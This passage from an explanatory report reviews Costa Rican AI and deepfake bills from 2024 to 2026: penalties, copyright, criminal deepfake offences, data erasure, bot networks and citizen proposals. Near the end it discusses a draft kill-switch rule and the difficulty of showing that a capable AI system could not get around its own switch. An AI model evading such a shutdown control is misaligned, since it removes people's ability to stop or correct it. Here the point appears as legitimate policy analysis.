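The committee replaced the list of areas in which systems would need authorisation with a test, so that only high-risk systems would need it. The definition of high risk is broad, covering any system that could harm fundamental rights, health, safety or due process, or decisively affect access to jobs, education, justice or essential services. Software that sorts job applications would probably qualify. The law would take effect on publication, but the executive would have 18 months to write the detailed rules, three times as long as in the original bill. Until the rules appeared,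 companies with high-risk systems would need a permit but have no procedure for getting one.

The rewrite does not resolve Sancho Rivera's doubts about the State's capacity either. Rodriguez Maffioli (2025) shares these doubts, and listed the lack of effective supervisory authorities and the high cost of compliance among the problems of regulating AI in a presentation that covered all three general bills.

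The committee dealt with the biometric problem by deleting article 7, which went further than the criticism required. Sancho Rivera had asked for a definition of serious crimes and had objected to a ban without exceptions. Police would presumably need MICITT's authorisation for a high-risk system to identify faces in a crowd, but this bill would no longer require a judge's order.

Article 5 still defines real-time biometric identification, deepfakes, generative AI and training data, although no later article uses these terms. The definitions are probably left over from deleted articles. The original had rules on the use of a person's voice or image, access to records of training material, and copyright, none of which remain.

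Funding remains a problem. Article 11 would let MICITT pay for its new work from an existing budget programme for scientific and technological development, with the finance ministry's approval. But there is still no estimate of the cost, and the new work would compete for money with whatever the programme already funds.

The institutional faults were easier to correct. MICITT is now the lead body, replacing a directorate that did not exist. Article 10 requires it to coordinate with several institutions, including the "Personal Data Protection Agency". This must mean PRODHAB, whose actual name is the Agency for the Protection of Inhabitants' Data.

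### The fines

The rewrite's main addition is a set of penalties in three bands:

- **Very serious breaches**, meaning conduct that this law or related laws expressly prohibit: 11 to 15 base salaries.
- **Serious breaches**, meaning failures to meet essential duties for high-risk systems: six to ten.
- **Minor breaches**, meaning formal or lower-risk failures: one to five.

At the 2025 base salary of 462,200 colones, the top fine would be about 6.9 million colones, or roughly 14,000 US dollars. That could hurt a small Costa Rican company but would matter little to a multinational. The temporary ban would be a more serious threat to a large provider.

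Article 14 also ties the fines to the wrong law. It cites Law 7333, the organic law of the judiciary, instead of Law 7337 of 1993, which defines the base salary and which bill 23.919 cites correctly. A court might treat the error as a typing mistake, but a company facing a fine would have good reason to contest it.

The penalty bands are also vaguely defined. The bill does not specify which duties for high-risk systems are "essential", and it leaves the criteria for classifying breaches to the regulations. Few prohibitions remain. Article 8 bans social scoring by the State, subliminal manipulation of vulnerable groups and court decisions made without effective human participation. The bill would not restrict scoring by private companies unless the system counted as high risk. It also no longer bans using AI to write bills.

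### Copyright and AI training

Article 13 of the original bill 24.484 prohibited training AI on protected works without their authors' permission. The October 2025 text dropped that ban and three related provisions, as *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales* (Debrús Jiménez, 2026) reported on the news site CulturaCR.net. The article described the ban as the only protection of its kind to come up for discussion in the Assembly, and its headline attributed the deletion to a request from MICITT.

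The ministry's reasons for the change are not clear from the bill. The new text includes a principle that copyright must be balanced against the public interest in education, research and access to knowledge, which may reflect those reasons.

Mauricio Ramírez Mora, an engineer at the Instituto Tecnológico, raised a practical concern about the ban when he asked whether someone building a small AI system for a single course would need permission from every rights holder. A ban without exceptions would probably have required this. Permission would also have been difficult to get, because Costa Rica has an organisation that collects fees for music but no working one for written works. Authors' groups set one up in 2012, but *Derechos de autor de los escritores* (Debrús Jiménez, 2026) found that it never collected anything. An exception for teaching and research would have met Ramírez Mora's concern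 without removing the protection against commercial developers.

Óscar Castillo of the Costa Rican Book Chamber told Debrús Jiménez that the deletion violated copyright law and international agreements. This legal argument is hard to accept, because removing a clause from a bill does not change existing copyright law. Authors keep any protection that law already gives them against unlicensed training, and if it gives them none, the deletion cannot have violated it. The new balancing principle could still weaken authors' position in court. The chamber's stronger complaint is that nobody consulted it. It plans to request hearings with every party in the Assembly and has not ruled out going to the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court.

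### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Bill 23.919 joined the human rights committee's agenda on 29 February 2024, and the Universidad de Costa Rica still described it as under study there in February 2026. It is unclear whether the committee has issued an affirmative majority report. The request for the university's opinion, dated 10 March 2025, does not show that the report was still pending then, because committees sometimes consult universities after reporting, as the science committee did with 23.771. If the earlier filing date is right, Bill 23.919 will reach its four-year limit in September 2027.

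Bill 24.484 has until August 2028. The OECD's *Law for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems (24484)* (2026) listed it in May 2026 as proposed or under development. That entry still mentioned a ban on the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, which the committee had removed from the bill seven months earlier.

The table compares the latest known texts of the three general bills.

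| | 23.771 (September 2024) | 23.919 (March 2025) | 24.484 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | MICITT, with opinions from SUTEL | MICITT, with a nine-member commission | MICITT |
| Risk tiers | Four, with examples | A certificate for high-risk projects, with details left to regulations | High risk defined in the bill, other categories left to regulations |
| Main prohibitions | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, some biometric systems | Discrimination, including in health care; AI disinformation and deceptive media | State social scoring, subliminal manipulation of vulnerable groups, court decisions without effective human participation |
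| Penalties | None of its own | Fines of 5 to 20 base salaries | Fines of 1 to 15 base salaries and temporary bans |

If the plenary passed all three bills as they stand, a hospital introducing an AI diagnostic system could need a human rights assessment for MICITT and SUTEL, a certificate from the commission and an authorisation from MICITT.

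## Bills on deepfakes, online manipulation and personal data, 2024 to 2026

The general AI bills do little about deepfakes. Bill 23.771 requires disclosure but sets no penalty, and the current text of bill 24.484 only defines the term. Between September 2024 and May 2026, deputies filed three narrower bills that would punish deepfakes or related deception with prison, and a fourth on erasing personal data. None of the four appears to have become law.

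### A crime of deep falsification

Bill 24.589 entered the Assembly on 25 September 2024 and went to the legal affairs committee. It would add one article to the Penal Code's section on computer crimes. The State Distance University (UNED, 2025) reproduced the article in its opinion to the committee. Anyone who used AI to manipulate, alter, fabricate, produce or reproduce video, images or voice in order to commit crimes, "faltas a la verdad" (departures from the truth) or other acts to the detriment of a person's integrity would face one to six years in prison.

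A prosecutor would have to prove that AI was used and that the defendant committed one of the five acts for one of the purposes, but not that the result looked real or deceived anyone. The bill's explanatory statement defines deepfakes as files manipulated to seem original, authentic and real. The article omits that definition, so it might cover an obvious caricature of a president made with an image generator.

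It is unclear whether "to the detriment of a person's integrity" applies to all three purposes or only to the last. If it applies to all three, the maker must intend an act that harms someone. Otherwise, any untruth told with an AI image could be a crime, including a hotel advertisement that shows a beach the hotel does not have. Judges should read criminal law narrowly and would probably choose the first reading, but the committee could remove the ambiguity by moving a few words.

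The article also has a large gap because it requires the use of AI for every act it lists, including reproduction. Someone who forwards a deepfake through an ordinary messaging app has not used AI to reproduce it and would probably escape punishment, even though most people who see a deepfake see it because someone forwarded it.

The bill's title misidentifies the Penal Code as Law 4373 of 15 November 1970. The code is Law 4573 of 4 May 1970, as cited in the title of a later defamation bill, *Reforma al Código Penal Ley N.º4573 del 04 de mayo de 1970* (Alpízar Loaiza, 2026). The new crime would also become article 237, and the number of every later article would rise by one. References to those articles in other laws would then point to the wrong provisions unless deputies corrected them too.

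### UNED's advice

UNED's letter of 7 July 2025 contains four staff opinions that partly contradict each other. In the shortest, Nancy Arias Mora, legal adviser to the university's council, supported the bill because technology is making fraud more sophisticated. She also found that the bill did not affect university autonomy. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica reached the same conclusion about autonomy that October in its *Pronunciamiento sobre consultas legislativas relativas a los proyectos de ley* (2025), a single reply covering more than two dozen bills.

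Rodrigo Campos Cordero, who directs the school of social sciences and humanities, objected to the words "through artificial intelligence". He argued that people can also make convincing fakes with Photoshop, After Effects or Audacity, and that courts cannot extend a criminal offence by analogy to cover them. He also thought the article should protect society as well as individuals, and proposed his own wording.

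| Element | Bill 24.589 | Campos Cordero's version |
|---|---|---|
| Means | AI | Any technical or digital means |
| Acts | Manipulating, altering, fabricating, producing or reproducing | The same, without "manipulating" |
| Material | Video, images or voice | The same |
| Interests protected | A person's integrity | A person's integrity, the administration of justice, political stability and social peace |
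| Prison term | One to six years | One to six years |

His first change is a clear improvement. A victim suffers the same harm whichever program the forger used, and prosecutors would no longer need to prove that a video came from an AI system. The change would also cover people who knowingly forward a fake to hurt someone. But the additions in the fourth row are dangerous. "Political stability" and "social peace" are too vague by his own argument for strict wording, and a government could use them against a satirist.

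The school of exact and natural sciences recommended narrowing the offence to cases of real harm or clear intent to damage someone's integrity, with safeguards for free expression, art and academic work. It also asked for public education and periodic reviews of the law.

The university's digital transformation team was the most critical and recommended that deputies not pass the bill as written. It pointed out that "integrity" could mean physical, moral or reputational integrity, and asked for a definition of deepfakes and exceptions for parody, research and art. The bill gave victims no way to get compensation or have a fake removed, though for many of them removal would be more urgent than a conviction.

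The team also questioned placing the offence among computer crimes, which prosecutors can pursue on their own initiative. Victims of crimes against honour, such as defamation, must bring the case themselves. Moving deepfakes to that category would make it harder for the authorities to prosecute a joke that its target didn't mind, but would leave victims to track down anonymous forgers without the State's help. An offence that prosecutors could pursue only after the victim complained might avoid both problems.

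Some of the team's other requests were excessive. It wanted any system that uses AI to manipulate audiovisual material to undergo technical and ethical review before use, which could apply to phone camera filters. It also suggested making the offence a chapter of a comprehensive AI law such as bill 23.919. That would bring the rules together, but victims would have to wait for deputies to agree on the rest of the law, including provisions on certificates, commissions and farm credit.

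The council's committee on bills supported passing bill 24.589 once deputies amended it to reflect all the opinions and Campos Cordero's wording. Deputies could not follow this advice in full, because his version widens the offence and the scientists' version narrows it. The committee could still combine the better parts by dropping the AI requirement, keeping the focus on harm to a person and adding the exceptions.

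There is no sign that the legal affairs committee has done this or reported on the bill. In its reply, the Instituto Tecnológico marked several other bills as rewritten or already reported, but not this one. Bill 24.589 will lapse in September 2028 if deputies take no action.

### Erasing personal data

The next bill, 25.163, does not mention AI and is only slightly connected with it. In *Ley para garantizar el derecho a la supresión de información*, Deputy Yonder Salas Durán (2025) proposed a right to be forgotten under Law 8968, the data protection law. Salas Durán was mainly concerned with people who have paid off a debt but still cannot borrow because of their credit record.

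Under the bill, people could have their data erased if the purpose for holding it had ended, if they withdrew consent or if the processing was unlawful. Organisations could keep data that might affect a person for at most four years after the underlying obligation or legal relationship ended. Banks would have to update their records with the financial regulator, SUGEF, every year and delete expired entries.

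The existing regulations under Law 8968 allow organisations to keep such data for ten years, but the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set a four-year limit for credit histories. PRODHAB applied the four-year limit in 2020 when it ordered a lender to delete a customer's overdue debts from 2011 and 2015.

For credit records, the bill would mostly write the court's limit into law, but the period would start on a different date. The court counted from when a lender declared the debt uncollectable or the borrower paid after collection proceedings, whereas the bill would count from the end of the obligation or the relationship, whichever is later. A lender could argue that a debt it has written off but never recovered has not ended, and so keep the record for longer than the court allows.

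The bill would let PRODHAB issue binding guidelines on deleting credit data and would require it to run a fast complaints procedure and publish an annual report on compliance and sanctions. The bill creates no new fines.

The bill would affect AI mainly through automated credit scoring. Scoring systems could no longer use expired records, but the bill has no rule for models that banks have already trained on them. It also would not give rejected borrowers the right to challenge an automated decision, as the current text of 24.484 would. The bill amends only two articles of a 2011 law, so it falls far short of updating data protection for AI. Its four-year period expires in 2029.

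### The "anti-troll" bill

QCostarica's *Artificial intelligence could taint Costa Rica's 2026 elections* reported warnings from strategists, deputies and academics that deepfakes could distort the campaign for the February 2026 elections and that there were few legal means of punishing their use. Bill 25.379 was introduced weeks before the vote, in a month when deputies could take it up only if the executive called for it.

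*Ley contra la manipulación de la opinión pública y la voluntad popular*, proposed by deputy Gilberto Campos Cruz, would imprison people who manipulate public debate through networks of fake, automated or paid accounts. Campos Cruz cited named studies, unlike the ChatGPT bill, which gave statistics without naming their authors. Universidad Latina, a private university, had examined 482,000 accounts in October and November 2025 and judged 17% of them fake. The bill also cites a network of 233 accounts and pages that Meta removed in 2022 and linked to a public relations firm with offices in Costa Rica.

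AI appears in two definitions. A "troll" is a person or fake account that repeatedly uses automated systems or AI to spread false, misleading, hostile or provocative content, in order to distort debate and deceive the public. A "bot" is an undeclared account run wholly or partly by software or AI for manipulation. Someone who posts abuse only by hand does not meet the first definition, but an organisation made up entirely of such people could still count as a "troll farm".

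Article 4 prohibits ten practices, including running networks of fake accounts, simulating public support, knowingly spreading disinformation on a mass scale, hiding who pays for a political campaign online, and damaging reputations through mass digital harassment. Each is punishable by four to eight years in prison. The sentence rises to six to twelve years for public officials acting in office, for people who allow or promote foreign participation or funding in an election, and for members of criminal organisations.

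These penalties are severe and poorly graded. A campaign worker who deliberately concealed the funding of some online advertisements would face the same range of penalties as someone who tried to change the result of a referendum. The minimum penalty is also four times the minimum in the deepfake bill, although one convincing video could damage a candidate more than hundreds of fake accounts.

The prohibitions cover companies as well as people, but the only penalty is prison, so a company itself could not be punished. Prosecutors might pursue its managers instead. The same would apply to the public relations firm whose case helped to justify the bill.

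Article 9 protects political criticism, satire, parody, individual opinions and "ethical" journalism, unless they form part of deliberate, systematic and organised manipulation. This should keep a lone user with a second account out of prison. The word "ethical" is a mistake because it gives prosecutors a reason to judge a newspaper's standards before deciding whether the law protects it.

The electoral court would report suspected crimes to public prosecutors, who would investigate them. Article 8 would also require digital operators to tell the court whether they use automation. The definition covers anyone who provides digital strategy, content, communication or advertising on social networks, whether or not the work is political. An agency that schedules posts for a bakery would therefore have to report to the court, though the bill sets no penalty for failing to do so.

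The bill does not appear to have advanced since the election. It has until January 2030.

### Sexual deepfakes

The new Assembly's first known bill on AI-generated content is bill 25.586, *Ley contra la violencia sexual digital*, which Dobles Camargo proposed in May 2026. It would add a chapter on digital sexual violence to Law 8589, which punishes violence against women, and it expressly covers AI-generated images.

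Article 44 would set a prison term of four to eight years for anyone who generates, publishes, distributes, sells or exchanges intimate or sexual photographs, video or audio without the consent of the woman who appears in them. It would cover both real material and material created or altered with AI or other software. Article 45 would set a term of two to four years for threatening to create or spread such material in order to force a woman to do something. Both ranges would rise by a third if the victim was a minor or had a disability, or if the offender sought profit, which would bring the maximum under article 44 to ten years and eight months.

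This is much better drafted than 24.589. The offence depends on consent, which is easier to establish than harm to "integrity", and it covers people who share a fake as well as those who make one. It also does not require the use of AI, so using ordinary editing software would not be a defence.

The bill's main weakness is that it protects only women. Claudia Dobles Camargo acknowledges that anyone can be a victim, but she chose Law 8589 because women are about 90% of the victims of non-consensual sharing of intimate images, according to a United Nations report she cites. The new chapter would not protect a teenage boy whose classmates put his face on a pornographic video. The deepfake bill would protect him, but with a lower penalty for the offender.

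The prison terms also look high next to the foreign laws in the bill's comparison. Spain punishes the sharing of intimate images with three months to one year in prison, or a fine. France sets a maximum of two years, Italy sets a range of one to six, and Mexico's federal law sets a range of three to six. No country in the comparison has a minimum as high as four years or a maximum as high as eight. Dobles Camargo does not explain why Costa Rica needs longer sentences, or why creating an image that nobody else sees should carry a heavier sentence than blackmailing a woman with one.

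The comparison includes Belgian, Spanish and Australian rules for getting images taken down, but the bill itself has none. UNED's digital team had found the same omission in bill 24.589. The bill also has drafting errors. Its title refers to a chapter XI but article 1 refers to a chapter VI, and the two give different years for Law 8589. The bill was still at an early stage when last documented and does not appear to have received a plenary vote.

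### A new Assembly

The deputies elected in February took office in May 2026. Because of the ban on consecutive terms, Salas Durán and Campos Cruz left, as did everyone who had been a deputy when bill 24.589 was introduced. Their bills remained in the Assembly, and new deputies can take them up without filing them again. La Nación's *Diputados podrían perder sus credenciales por conflictos de interés* reported that deputy Antonio Trejos had revived an inherited bill on removing deputies for serious misconduct. No new deputy appears to have publicly revived any of the AI bills.

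The outgoing Assembly could move quickly when it wanted to. *Cierre de Asamblea 2022-2026* (2026), by the Observatorio de la Política Nacional, a monitoring project at the University of Costa Rica, criticised the Assembly's low productivity in its last weeks. But it also described the finance committee's unanimous approval of a passenger train loan in April, after "expeditious and preferential" treatment since December. The AI bills did not have that kind of cross-party backing.

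The new president, Laura Fernández, put crime first. La Nación's *Estos son los seis proyectos de seguridad* listed her six security bills, which covered police self-defence, repeat offenders, prison work, criminal associations, clandestine airstrips and criminal records. The package is weak evidence of her views on AI, since one would not expect a security package to include an AI law, but there is no sign of a government bill on the subject.

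### Proposals from outside the Assembly

In August 2026, Tania Aizenman submitted a draft law on AI and robotics to the Assembly's office for popular initiatives and citizen services. She founded Alygn, an AI governance company registered in Texas, and runs it with Cynthia Córdoba, a former deputy, according to *Ticas impulsan iniciativa para que IA esté al servicio de la humanidad* (Murillo, 2026).

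This office receives citizens' proposals and makes them available to deputies. A deputy must adopt a proposal before it becomes a bill that the Assembly can process. Citizens can introduce a bill without a deputy only through the formal popular initiative in article 123 of the Constitution, which requires the support of at least 5% of registered voters. No deputy appears to have adopted Aizenman's draft by December 2026.

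The draft aims to protect life, dignity and fundamental rights and to reduce the risk of catastrophic or existential harm from AI. As Murillo reported, it has four main parts:

- **A kill switch:** every AI system or robot operating in Costa Rica would need a mechanism that lets people stop or contain it. No system could disable its own switch, and operators would have to keep a permanent record of each activation and notify the authorities.
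- **A dignity certificate:** an international consortium of universities would test systems against eight criteria. The test would examine whether a system treats people with dignity, keeps to its declared functions and allows human review and audits.
- **Liability:** the law would set rules on responsibility for harm caused by AI systems and robots.
- **Coordination:** Costa Rica would offer to host a voluntary mechanism through which leading developers, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, could coordinate to prevent disasters.

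The kill switch makes most sense for robots and other machines on Costa Rican soil. Many AI systems that Costa Ricans use run in data centres abroad, where the country has little power to enforce its rules, as Technical Services warned about bill 24.484. Cutting off local access to a dangerous model would not stop it from running elsewhere. The ban on systems disabling their own switches sets a goal, but developers would still have to solve the technical problem of showing that a capable system could not get around its switch.

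The coordination plan is better suited to reducing existential risk, because that risk depends largely on what the big developers do. A small country with no leading AI laboratory might be an acceptable host, but participation would be voluntary, and a Costa Rican law could not make the companies come. The certificate raises a different concern, because Aizenman's company works in AI governance and could benefit commercially from a compulsory standard. The draft addresses this with an independent consortium of three chambers, designed so that no single interest can control it.

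In September, the Chamber of Blockchain, Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies (CBIAT) presented a framework law on digital sovereignty that covers AI, privacy, digital identity, smart contracts and digital assets. The proposal has 808 articles, about 17 times as many as bill 23.919, the longest of the three general AI bills. Stephanie Sánchez, the chamber's president, told Murillo that it would become eight bills. The first would set out the basic guarantees, and the others would cover subjects such as the classification of digital assets and rules for cryptocurrency exchanges.

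CBIAT invited deputies, companies, universities and public bodies to revise the text. Daniela Avendaño, one of its founders, said CBIAT did not claim to have all the answers. No deputy appears to have filed the framework law or any other new AI bill between September and early December 2026. Sánchez wanted to present the follow-up bills within three to six months, which would be between late December 2026 and late March 2027.
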